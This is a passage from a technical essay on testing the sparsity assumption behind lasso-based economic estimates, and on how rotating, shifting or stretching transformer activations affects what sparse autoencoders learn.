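The first test applies an idea that Hausman popularised in 1978. The null hypothesis is that a few controls are enough to predict the outcome, and a few are enough to predict the treatment. If so, post-double-selection estimates the treatment effect $\beta$ as precisely as possible (assuming outcome errors of constant variance). OLS is less precise, but it centres on the right value whether or not the coefficients are sparse. Under the null, then, the two estimates should differ only by the extra noise in OLS. The statistic is

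$$H = \frac{\hat\beta_{\text{OLS}} - \hat\beta_{\text{sparse}}}{s_H}, \qquad s_H^2 \approx s_{\text{OLS}}^2 - s_{\text{sparse}}^2$$

where $s_{\text{OLS}}$ and $s_{\text{sparse}}$ are the standard errors of the two estimates. The approximation for $s_H$ again assumes constant error variance, and Kolesár and colleagues also give a formula based on lasso residuals that does without it. In large samples $H$ follows a standard normal distribution under the null, so the test rejects at the 5% level when $H$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

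The result requires errors that are independent across observations, without extreme tails and with variances that do not vanish. It also requires $p/n$ to stay below one and the number of non-redundant controls to grow with $n$.

The test can reject sparsity over a small difference between the two estimates. With constant error variances, sparsity can at best reduce the variance of the estimate to $1 - p/n$ times that of OLS. If there is one control for every five observations, $s_H$ is half the standard error of the sparse estimate, so the test rejects once the estimates differ by about that standard error. Some researchers report a sparse estimate next to OLS as a robustness check. Kolesár and colleagues object that this is backwards, because a disagreement is evidence against sparsity, not against OLS.

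The test has little power, however, when OLS is very noisy. For violent crime, OLS gives 0.006 with a standard error of 0.755, and post-double-selection gives −0.160 with a standard error of 0.112. The approximation yields $s_H = 0.747$ and $H = 0.22$, far from rejection. With these standard errors, the test would not have rejected any sparse estimate between about −1.46 and 1.47.

### Comparing the residuals

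The second test checks whether lasso leaves too much unexplained. If the researcher knew which few regressors mattered, she could regress on those alone, then on all of them, and use a standard F-test to check whether the rest explain more than chance would. She does not know which ones matter, but if the sparsity assumption holds, the lasso residuals are close enough to those from the regression on those few to replace them in the F-test.

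Let $\hat\epsilon_i$ be the lasso residuals and $e_i$ the OLS residuals. Let $P$ be the matrix that turns the observed outcomes into OLS fitted values. Its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$, the leverage, is the weight of observation $i$ in its own fitted value. The statistic is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i \hat\epsilon_i^2 - \sum_i e_i^2 - \sum_i P_{ii}\,\hat\epsilon_i^2}{\sqrt{2\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij}^2\,\hat\epsilon_i^2\,\hat\epsilon_j^2}}$$

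The first two terms measure how much larger the squared residuals are under lasso than under OLS. OLS would reduce them somewhat even with useless regressors, by fitting noise, and the third term subtracts the expected size of that reduction. The denominator is its standard deviation. $T$ is also standard normal under the null in large samples, but only a large positive value is evidence against sparsity, so the test rejects at the 5% level when $T$ is at least 1.645.

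Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 200 regressors, all observations have the same leverage, and the squared lasso residuals are of similar size and sum to 1,000. If OLS improved the fit only by fitting noise, its squared residuals would sum to about 800, with a standard deviation of about 18. The test therefore rejects if they sum to about 771 or less.

The null hypothesis is that some set of $s$ regressors approximates the regression with a total squared error of order $s$, where $s\log p$ is small compared with $\sqrt{p}$. The test needs no $k_0$ because this condition makes lasso's errors negligible next to the noise. The errors add an amount of order $s\log p$ to lasso's squared residuals, while the random variation in the gap between lasso and OLS is of order $\sqrt{p}$.

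Other conditions rule out leverages close to one, errors with heavy tails or vanishing variance, and extreme regressor values. Lasso must also achieve its usual accuracy. The null hypothesis allows many negligible coefficients, and Kolesár and colleagues suggest in their slides that no test can distinguish this approximate sparsity from exact sparsity.

### Results for the three studies

Kolesár and colleagues applied the Hausman test to each outcome in the three economic studies. They also ran the residual test on both the regression that predicts the outcome and the one that predicts the treatment. The table gives p-values in percent, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if sparsity holds. The last column gives the range for the treatment regression across all the encodings they tried.

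| Outcome | Hausman | Residual test, outcome | Residual test, treatment | Treatment, all encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 to 2.2 |
| Property crime | 82.6 | 12.0 | 28.8 | 0.0 to 39.9 |
| Murder | 21.0 | 43.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 26.0 |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 11.0 to 96.6 |
| Trump vote minus average Republican vote | 6.1 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
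| Trump vote, 2016 election | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 1.4 |
| Trump vote, primaries | 15.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.6 |

In the original encodings, at least one test rejects sparsity at the 5% level for six of the seven outcomes, all but property crime. Running three tests per outcome raises the chance of a false rejection to as much as 15%, but all six rejections remain if the threshold is divided by three.

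For five outcomes, no encoding passes both kinds of test. Four of these outcomes fail on the treatment regression in every encoding. The fifth, semi-skilled Black workers, fails on the outcome regression, where the p-value rounds to zero in every encoding. With the stricter threshold, the number of outcomes falls to three, because violent crime and the first voting outcome each have an encoding that passes. But these passes are the most favourable results from many encodings, so they are weak evidence that those encodings are sparse.

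The test results for the murder and property crime regressions depend on the encoding, as they should if sparsity depends on it. In the original encoding, the murder regression fails while the property crime regression passes. The murder regression passes with some offsets, and the property crime regression fails under some ways of centring the variables.

The violent crime result also casts doubt on the apparent precision of the sparse estimate. With 294 controls and 576 observations, sparsity should reduce the standard error to about 70% of the OLS figure, unless the error variances differ greatly between observations. The reported standard error is 15% of the OLS figure. A likely reason is that the full set of controls predicts the abortion rate almost perfectly. The abortion rate has a standard deviation of 0.083, and the residuals from its OLS regression on all the controls have a standard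 deviation of 0.004. A lasso that keeps only a few controls leaves more of the abortion rate unexplained, and post-double-selection uses this leftover variation to estimate the effect on crime. The rejection in the treatment regression indicates that the discarded controls could have predicted part of that variation.

To check for false alarms, Kolesár and colleagues kept the real controls and replaced the outcomes and treatments with random noise, so that every true coefficient was zero. Over 10,000 draws per design, the tests rejected sparsity between 1.5% and 5.6% of the time at a nominal 5% level. This is reassuring, but it is the easiest case of sparsity because there are no relevant controls for lasso to miss.

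Little is known about the tests' power, or how often they reject when sparsity fails. Calculating it would require a theory of how lasso behaves without sparsity, and Kolesár and colleagues know of no results they could use. The tests had enough power to reject in these datasets, but a pass elsewhere could mean either that the encoding is sparse or that the test is weak. Kolesár and colleagues therefore recommend the tests as a check on an encoding that the researcher has already defended on other grounds. They advise against using the result to choose between estimators, which is called pretesting and which ordinary standard errors do not account for.

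### The "illusion of sparsity"

Economists debated whether their data are sparse before these tests appeared. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) supports using data to select variables but calls even approximate sparsity a very strong assumption. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tried to estimate the degree of sparsity, and the paper's subtitle calls sparsity an illusion.

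Their Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown coefficients, and updates it with the data. Each coefficient is non-zero with probability $q$, and the non-zero coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero. All values of $q$ are equally likely under the prior. The method estimates both $q$ and the variance of the normal distribution from the data, so it can handle many regressors either by dropping most of them or by keeping them with small coefficients.

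Only one of six well-known datasets, on murder rates in US states, pointed to a very low $q$. There, a single control (squared income) entered the model 65% of the time and hardly any other did. For US industrial production, the most likely $q$ was about 0.23, or 30 of 130 predictors, but it was unclear which 30. For economic growth and for court rulings on government seizures of property, the data favoured using every predictor. Models restricted to five or ten predictors generally forecast held-back data less well, except in the murder dataset.

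The same murder data fail the residual test above, but the failure is in the regression that predicts the abortion rate. The outcome regression passes, with a p-value of 43.3%. Giannone and colleagues modelled only the outcome, so the two findings are compatible.

In simulations with 100 regressors and 200 observations, Giannone and colleagues mostly recovered the true share of non-zero coefficients. Their method tended to overestimate sparsity when the regressors explained only 5% of the variance. Lasso did much worse when all 100 coefficients were non-zero. It set most of the small ones to zero even though they mattered collectively, so a short list of selected variables is not evidence that the true model is sparse.

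In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, a reply to an earlier draft, Fava and Lopes (2020) argue that the prior itself favours dense models, because including a regressor with a tiny coefficient fits the data about as well as excluding it. To test this, they added two regressors of pure noise to each of five datasets. The model included them less than 4% of the time in the murder data, but 71% and 48% of the time in data on stock returns. They also replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, which makes large coefficients more plausible and tiny ones less so. With this change, only 7 of the 130 predictors in the industrial production data entered the model more than half the time. In the court data, the number fell from 106 to 30 of 138.

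These experiments show that the estimate depends on the prior. However, Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of noise regressors per dataset, and in their simulation both priors picked the wrong variables when the noise was high. Giannone and colleagues had acknowledged that their method could do badly if a normal distribution described the non-zero coefficients poorly. The underlying difficulty is telling zeros from very small values, so the dispute does not establish that economic data are dense. Both sides agree that researchers should not assume sparsity without evidence.

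Whether a regression is sparse also depends on the encoding. Any coefficient vector becomes sparse under some rotation, so Giannone and colleagues conclude that asking about sparsity makes sense only if the encoding was chosen without looking at the response variable.

### The need for an unpenalised benchmark

The tests of Kolesár and colleagues need neither a limit on the number of non-zero coefficients nor a prior for their size, because OLS provides a benchmark that remains valid if sparsity fails. The Hausman test uses the OLS estimate of $\beta$, and the residual test uses the squared OLS residuals. Both tests become unreliable as $p$ approaches $n$. Once there are as many linearly independent regressors as observations, OLS fits every outcome exactly, so its residuals are zero whether or not the true coefficients are sparse. It also can no longer separate the effect of the treatment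 from that of the controls. A test then needs another benchmark, as it would in the inner problem of an SAE, which usually has more atoms than the activation has entries.

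## Rotating or shifting the activations

With a fixed dictionary, finding an SAE's code is a lasso problem, so the code depends on the coordinates, as lasso solutions do. For example, with two atoms along the axes, a penalty weight of 1 and an activation of (3, 0), the solution uses one atom and shrinks its coefficient from 3 to 2. If the activation rotates by 45 degrees but the atoms don't, the solution uses both atoms and the loss rises. If the atoms rotate too, the code and loss are the same as before the rotation.

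| Activation | Atoms | Lasso code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | along the axes | 2, 0 | 2.50 |
| (2.12, 2.12) | along the axes | 1.12, 1.12 | 3.24 |
| (2.12, 2.12) | rotated by 45 degrees | 2, 0 | 2.50 |

Because an SAE learns its atoms, the third row is open to it.

### Why a rotation leaves the codes alone

A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, so it preserves lengths and angles. Mirror reflections also satisfy this condition. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that reordering the entries of every activation or flipping their signs does not change the SAE objective. The proof uses only $Q^\top Q = I$, so it holds for every rotation and reflection.

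Suppose an SAE has been trained on activations $h$, and someone replaces each $h$ with $Qh$. Change the SAE's parameters as follows:

$$W_e' = W_e Q^\top, \qquad b_e' = b_e, \qquad D' = QD, \qquad b_d' = Q\,b_d$$

The new code, reconstruction and error are then

$$\sigma(W_e Q^\top Q h + b_e) = \sigma(W_e h + b_e) = z$$

$$QDz + Q\,b_d = Q\hat h$$

$$\|Qh - Q\hat h\|_2^2 = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2$$

The code is the same, so any penalty on it and the total loss are the same too. This holds for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU because the inputs to $\sigma$ have not changed.

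The rule that fixes the scale of the atoms also survives. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes two versions of it: rescaling every atom to length 1 after each training step, or multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its atom. Both depend only on the atoms' lengths, which $Q$ preserves. (A map that stretches some directions more than others would change these lengths as well as the error.)

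Since $Q^\top$ reverses the rotation, each SAE for the original activations corresponds to exactly one SAE for the rotated activations, with the same codes and the same loss. The optimal dictionaries for the rotated activations are therefore the rotated versions of the optimal dictionaries for the original ones. This means the optimal atoms are equivariant and their codes are invariant, although the optimal dictionary may not be unique.

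The algebra also shows where the analogy with lasso fails. In the inner problem, the activation is the response $y$ and the atoms are the regressors $X$. Rotating both gives $Qy$ and $QX$, and lasso is invariant to this because it only recombines the observations. Lasso is not generally invariant to recombining the regressors, which turns $X$ into $XA$. When the dictionary is learned, the atoms can rotate with the activations, so a rotation recombines only the observations.

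### Shifts and biases

The two biases deal with a shift in the same way. If every activation moves from $h$ to $h + c$, set

$$b_d' = b_d + c, \qquad b_e' = b_e - W_e c$$

and leave the weights as they are. The encoder's extra term $W_e c$ cancels, so the code stays the same. The reconstruction moves by $c$ along with the activation, so the error stays the same too. Some SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it, and then changing $b_d$ alone is enough.

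Shifts cause trouble for lasso only when the analyst then squares or multiplies the shifted variables, which an SAE does not do to its activations. But the SAE's biases must be able to adjust to the shift. Without biases, an SAE whose activations have a large average would need atoms just to represent that average. The latents for those atoms would be active on almost every input and incur the penalty each time.

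Researchers often subtract the average activation before training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an SAE trained on an image model, so that the latents capture variation around the average rather than an offset common to all inputs. If an SAE has both encoder and decoder biases, subtracting the average cannot change the lowest achievable loss. It can still help training, because biases initialized at zero are then already close to good values.

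### Rotating the codes instead

It would be easy to conclude that rotations never matter to an SAE. They matter a great deal when they act on the codes.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains this with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty and no nonlinear function. If $D$ has orthonormal columns and the encoder is $D^\top$, then replacing $D$ with $DR^\top$ for any rotation $R$ changes the code from $z$ to $Rz$ but leaves the reconstructions identical. The autoencoder therefore finds a subspace but has no preferred directions within it. A linear predictor that uses the whole code performs just as well after the rotation, because its weights can rotate too, but one that uses only one or two entries may perform much worse, because a signal that was in one entry is now spread over many.

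The sparsity penalty is lower in some bases for the code than in others. If a code has 4,096 entries, with one equal to 1 and the rest zero, a random rotation makes practically every entry non-zero and raises the L1 norm from 1 to about 51. About half the new entries are also negative, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. Lasso is fragile under the same kind of change.

That sensitivity is a nuisance in a regression, but an SAE depends on it, because a penalty that stayed constant under rotations of the code could not favour one set of atoms over another. The sensitivity is to how the atoms are oriented relative to the data. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a proof that turning a single atom towards the part of the activation that the other atoms leave unexplained can lower the loss, with everything else held fixed.

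### Which coordinates a transformer leaves open

Invariance to rotation matters because the coordinates of the residual stream largely have no fixed meaning. A transformer's sublayers read from the stream and write to it through matrices. If every activation in the stream changes from $h$ to $Gh$, where $G$ is a rotation, then multiplying each reading matrix by $G^\top$ on the right and each writing matrix by $G$ on the left compensates exactly. The attention patterns, the neuron values inside each sublayer and the model's output all stay the same.

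The obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each sublayer reads it. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. A rotation does not affect the division, because it preserves length, but it does interfere with the gains. With two coordinates and gains of 1 and 2, a 45-degree rotation would require the normalisation to multiply by

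$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix mixes the two coordinates, but an RMSNorm layer can only scale them separately. Sweeney proves that if any two coordinates have different gains in at least one normalisation layer, the only rotations that work are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. A pair could mix freely if its two gains were equal in every normalisation layer. In five public models, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with the same gain within one layer, but no pair with equal gains in all layers.

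LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the average of the entries, which rules out most sign flips. For example, centring (3, 4) gives (−0.5, 0.5), and then flipping the first sign gives (0.5, 0.5), but flipping the first sign before centring gives (−3.5, 3.5). Only reorderings and flipping all the signs at once are still allowed.

These limits depend on how the weights are stored, however. Multiplying the gains into the matrices applied to the normalised stream, then setting the gains to 1, leaves the network's function the same. RMSNorm then only divides by length, which rotations don't change. SliceGPT and QuaRot, two methods for running language models with less compute and memory, use this to rotate the activations. Under LayerNorm, subtracting the average still singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so a rotation has to keep that direction fixed up to sign.

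| Normalisation | Gains kept separate | Gains absorbed into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | reorderings and any sign flips | all rotations |
| LayerNorm | reorderings and one overall sign flip | rotations that keep the all-equal direction |

Sweeney checked the left-hand column on seven models, from the 60-million-parameter T5-small to Llama-3.1-8B, by applying random permitted changes and comparing the output scores. The largest difference in any model was 0.000128, which is rounding error. Changes that aren't permitted had much larger effects. For example, independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, shifted a score by 105.8.

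The results of a method that reports individual coordinates can depend on the choice of basis. Sweeney extracted steering vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from TinyLlama for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. After a permitted change of coordinates, the correspondingly transformed vectors had the same effect to within 0.00003, but the lists of their ten largest coordinates barely overlapped with the original lists. The atoms of an SAE are also directions and transform in the same way.

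### Moving an SAE to a related model

The proof covers one set of activations written in two coordinate systems. Two separately trained models have different activations, so experiments are needed to determine whether a rotation relates the two sets.

Sweeney tested what looks like an easy case, transferring an SAE from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its descendant Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had further training on mathematics. Sweeney used a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, trained on layer 14 of the first model, to reconstruct the second model's activations. The SAE was tried unchanged and with three kinds of correction fitted to activations from both models. The score is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average, so lower is better and a score of 1 is no better than predicting the average.

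| SAE and correction | Error on the Math model |
|---|---|
| New SAE trained on the Math model | 0.329 |
| Original SAE, no correction | 0.673 |
| Original SAE, best reordering | 0.817 |
| Original SAE, best reordering with sign flips | 0.942 |
| Original SAE, best rotation | 1.115 |

Every correction made the transfer worse. This is consistent with the proof, because the further training changed what the model computes as well as how the activations represent it. The training left most coordinates in place (for 96% of them, the best match afterwards was the same coordinate), so a rotation had little to undo. The fitting procedure also minimised the mismatch between the activations rather than the SAE's error.

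### Moving an SAE between independent models

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) reports the opposite result for models with no common ancestor. The main experiment uses nine versions of Pythia-70m that differ in their random seeds. Pythia-70m is a small open language model with 512 coordinates in its residual stream. A second experiment uses a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets.

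McCann trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on one Pythia model and applied it to the others. At most layers it did worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then used the Procrustes method to find the rotation $R$ that brings one model's activations on a batch of text as close as possible to the other's. The same SAE reconstructed the second model's activations well after this rotation. The table also gives the correlation between each latent's activity on the two models, averaged over latents.

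| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of latents, Pythia | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Explained variance, bracket model | negative inside the network | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of latents, bracket model | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |

Given the proof, we would expect this recovery if the second model's activations were the first model's expressed in different coordinates. McCann goes further and argues that separately trained models compute the same function up to a rotation, and that this rotation looks uniformly random. The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix averages 31.99, compared with about 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and the eigenvalues of $R$ are distributed like those of a random rotation.

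The correlations do not support a claim that strong. If the models were rotated copies of each other, each latent would behave identically on both after the correction, and the correlations would be close to 1. On Pythia, only 15% to 51% of latents reach a correlation of 0.5, depending on the layer. McCann acknowledges a remaining difference that no rotation removes.

Good reconstruction is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In the bracket model, McCann fed the SAE noise with the same average and correlations between coordinates as the real activations, and the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only aligned the directions of high variance could therefore restore most of the reconstruction without matching any concepts. The randomness of $R$ doesn't show that the models agree either, because fitting a rotation between unrelated activations could also give a random-looking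 result.

### The puzzle of the matching atoms

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared their dictionaries without any rotation. At the intermediate layers, atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 with their best matches in another dictionary, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the activations rotate by $R$ and the dictionary rotates with them, an atom $d_i$ becomes $Rd_i$. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and a randomly rotated copy of it is typically within 0.05 of zero. Even the best match among 4,096 atoms (eight per dimension, as in McCann's SAEs) would have a cosine of only about 0.16. If the atoms do line up without any correction, the rotation that repairs the SAE's reconstruction would misalign them.

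McCann interprets the result to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders read the activations along rotated directions, so cosine similarity is a misleading measure of whether two models have the same features. But the encoder and decoder of each SAE are trained together on the same activations, and McCann doesn't explain why only one of them would follow the rotation.

One possible explanation is that the dictionaries barely moved from a common starting point. McCann's Pythia data consisted of 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 activations, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used. If all the SAEs began with the same random atoms, short training could have changed mainly the encoders and left the atoms nearly alike. This is possible in principle. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of satellite data, includes as a baseline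 an SAE whose encoder trains while its atoms stay at their random initial values. Comparing each dictionary with its own starting point, and repeating the experiment with a different start for each SAE, would settle the question. Until then, the cosines are poor evidence for or against the rotation.

Other work supports the weaker claim that separately trained models use different coordinates. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 125-million-parameter language models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from different seeds. When two of them were aligned by the directions from which they read out the next token, their middle layers still represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. Oskin also inserted thirteen different fixed rotations into the network across 25 training runs. All of them led to models of the same quality, so the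 choice of frame appears to be arbitrary.

Oskin's result nonetheless counts against a single rotation for the whole model. If one model were a rotated copy of the other, aligning their outputs would have aligned their middle layers too. McCann avoids this problem by fitting a separate rotation at each point in the network, but an exact symmetry of the transformer doesn't allow that much freedom. Sweeney fitted one rotation across three layers of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were pretrained separately. It explained only 15% of the variance in new activations, while a general linear map explained 47%. Rotation thus seems to account for part of the difference between independent models, and how much it accounts for varies from case to case.

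### Adam depends on the axes

The proof shows that rotating the activations rotates the optimum, but not that training will reach that optimum. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates.

Plain gradient descent preserves the symmetry, because rotating the activations and the starting weights also rotates the gradient, and therefore every later step. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, does not preserve it, because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient, which depends on the axes. On the first step, this keeps little more than the gradient's signs. For example, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83), which also gives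 (1, 1), but converting this step back to the original coordinates gives (1.41, 0), which points 45 degrees away from the step computed without the rotation.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs changes Adam's updates in exactly the same way, but that this does not generally hold for rotations. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had the coordinates inside each attention head rotated. For comparison, other pairs differed only by a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$. With gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the perturbed ones. With Adam, the rotated pairs separated about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pairs at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine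 where the heads attend differed by 56%.

In a related experiment on low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen model), the two copies again separated under Adam but performed about equally well on new data. A similar result would be worrying for an SAE, because two dictionaries could have nearly the same loss and still contain different atoms.

Earlier studies measured how rotation affects Adam's performance. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam and found that it performed significantly worse when its parameter space was rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that performance worsened as the rotation mixed more of the parameters together, but stayed about the same when it mixed only the weights feeding into the same neuron. Rotating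 an SAE's activations mixes the encoder's weights in this limited way, which is mildly reassuring, although equal performance does not guarantee the same solution.

Rotating the data can have the same effect as rotating the parameters. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) studied a classification problem in which the ideal boundary is curved. After even a small rotation of the data, Adam learned a straight boundary, which for almost all angles was further from the ideal than the one gradient descent learned. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) chose the axes deliberately to take advantage of this sensitivity to the axes. Their method rotates the gradients before applying an update rule that depends on the axes, and it trained language models about 1.3 times as fast as a standard form of Adam.

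The starting weights can also favour the axes. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in images, lists the conditions under which training respects a rotation. Drawing each initial weight uniformly from an interval violates these conditions, because the resulting vectors fill a cube, which changes when rotated. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution is compatible with them, as is penalising the sum of squared weights during training.

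Adam therefore causes no problem for the coordinate changes that a transformer permits when its gains are kept separate. These are reorderings and sign flips, and Adam's updates change in the same way, so an SAE that starts from correspondingly changed weights and sees the same data in the same order will end with correspondingly changed atoms. The size of the effect on SAEs is unknown for other rotations, since none of these optimiser studies trained an SAE. Singh's paired design could measure it. One SAE would train on the original activations and another on rotated ones, from matching starting weights. Rotating the second dictionary back would then show how much Adam had made the two sets of atoms differ.

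## Stretching or whitening the activations

A rotation doesn't change an SAE's codes because it preserves lengths, and both terms of the loss depend on lengths. Other invertible maps, such as doubling one coordinate, also keep all the information in the activations, but they stretch some directions more than others.

### What a general map does to the loss

Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and suppose someone trains an SAE on $Ah$ instead of $h$. An atom $d_i$ that suited the old activations becomes $Ad_i$, whose length $s_i = \|Ad_i\|_2$ is generally not 1. To satisfy the unit-length rule, the new SAE has to divide the atom by $s_i$ and multiply the latent by it:

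$$A(z_i d_i) = (s_i z_i)\,\frac{Ad_i}{s_i}$$

In terms of the old codes and atoms, an L1 SAE trained on $Ah$ therefore minimises

$$(h-\hat h)^\top A^\top A\,(h-\hat h) + \lambda \sum_i s_i z_i$$

The matrix $A^\top A$ now weights the squared error, and the penalty weights each latent in proportion to the length $s_i$ of its mapped atom. If $A$ doubles the second of two coordinates, an error along that axis counts four times as much as before, and a latent whose atom lies along it is penalized twice as much. The penalty weights also depend on $A$ only through $A^\top A$, because $s_i^2 = d_i^\top A^\top A\, d_i$. For a rotation, $A^\top A$ is the identity, which gives Sweeney's result again. The alternative rule in *Aligned Training*, a penalty weighted by atom length, leads to the same weights.

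SAEs and lasso both penalize the use of latents or columns. In an SAE, the penalties can weigh more heavily on some latents than others, but they never mix one latent with another, so stretching the activations acts like rescaling lasso's columns rather than changing the baseline.

Reweighting the error can change the solution even without a sparsity penalty. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of highest variance without any penalty, also gives a different answer when one variable is measured in different units. In ordinary least squares, the entries of the activation are treated as observations, and changing their weights changes the coefficients unless the fit is exact.

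Rescaling a latent doesn't change its L0 penalty. A JumpReLU SAE can also multiply each threshold by $s_i$, so that only the error weights differ. TopK can select different latents after rescaling because it ranks them by size. With encoder outputs of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 and $k = 2$, it keeps the first two. If the map makes the third atom four times as long and leaves the other two unchanged, the outputs become 3, 1.2 and 1.6, and TopK keeps the first and third. If atoms can have any length, the SAE can use $Ad_i$ without rescaling the latents, so TopK's selection stays the same.

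### Multiplying everything by the same number

If $A$ multiplies every activation by a positive number $c$, all the $s_i$ equal $c$ and the loss becomes

$$c^2\left(\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i z_i\right)$$

An L1 SAE therefore finds the same atoms if the penalty weight is also multiplied by $c$. Earlier, lasso with a weight of 1 shrank an activation of (3, 0) to a coefficient of 2. Doubling the activation to (6, 0) with the same weight gives a coefficient of 5, or 2.5 in the old units. Doubling the weight as well gives 4, which is twice the original coefficient.

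Multiplying the activations by $c$ leaves a TopK SAE's atoms the same and multiplies its codes by $c$, because TopK has no penalty weight and scaling all the latents equally doesn't change their ranking. A JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty needs its penalty weight multiplied by $c^2$, because the squared error grows by that factor while the number of active latents doesn't change.

So a uniform change of scale is harmless if the researcher knows about it. But an L1 weight of 0.02 can have different effects in different models, because their activations differ in size.

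### When a stretch changes the preferred atoms

No such correction exists for a stretch that favours some directions. Take the activation (2, 2) and two rival dictionaries with two atoms each. One has its atoms along the axes and writes the activation as (2, 0) + (0, 2). The other writes it as (1, 2.5) + (1, −0.5). Both are exact, so only the penalty can separate them. With unit-length atoms, the L1 cost is the sum of the lengths of the two pieces, and doubling the second coordinate reverses the order:

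| | Original activation (2, 2) | Stretched activation (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, atoms along the axes | 4 | 6 |
| L1, slanted atoms | 3.81 | 6.51 |
| L0, either dictionary | 2 | 2 |

A single dictionary with all four atoms would not show this reversal. It could combine an axis atom with a slanted one, as (1.2, 0) + (0.8, 2). This code has the smallest total vector length both before the stretch (3.35) and after it (5.28).

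With three coordinates, the reversal can happen inside one dictionary. Suppose the atoms point along the first two axes, along (1, 1, 1) and along (1, 1, −1). The activation (2, 2, 0) is then either (2, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0), with an L1 penalty of 4, or (1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, −1), with a penalty of 3.46. Mixtures of the two codes have penalties in between. Doubling the third coordinate leaves the activation unchanged, since its third entry is zero, but raises the second code's penalty to 4.90. Minimizing the L1 penalty now selects the axis atoms, so a different pair of latents represents the same activation.

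Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a bound that explains the switch. With unit-length atoms and nonnegative latents, the L1 norm of an exact code is at least the length of the activation, with equality only if every active atom points in the same direction as the activation. The L1 penalty therefore favours atoms at small angles to the activation. The slanted pair starts at 35 degrees from (2, 2, 0) and ends at 55 degrees, while the axis atoms stay at 45.

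L0 is two in all these cases. More generally, the sparsest exact code uses the same latents in any coordinates, because $\sum_i z_i d_i = h$ whenever $\sum_i z_i Ad_i = Ah$ for an invertible map $A$. Invertible maps preserve the conditions under which such a code is unique for the same reason. But SAEs reconstruct only approximately, so the weight the error gives to each direction matters even without an L1 penalty. Suppose half the activations are (3, 0) and half are (0, 2), and an SAE has a single atom and no biases. An atom along the first axis leaves an average squared error of 2, and one along the second axis leaves 4.5. After the second coordinate is doubled, these errors become 8 and 4.5, so the best atom now lies along the second axis.

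### Whitening

Whitening is a deliberate stretch that removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whitening uses a matrix $A$ with $A^\top A = \Sigma^{-1}$, so an error counts in inverse proportion to the variance in its direction.

If both loss terms use the whitened activations, whitening also makes the earlier choice of coordinates irrelevant. Suppose someone has already replaced $h$ with $Bh$ for an invertible $B$. The covariance is now $B\Sigma B^\top$, and whitening weights an error in the original coordinates by

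$$B^\top (B\Sigma B^\top)^{-1} B = \Sigma^{-1}$$

The weights are the same for every $B$, so the two sets of whitened activations differ only by a rotation, which an SAE can absorb. The result still depends on the text used to collect the activations, because different text gives a different $\Sigma$.

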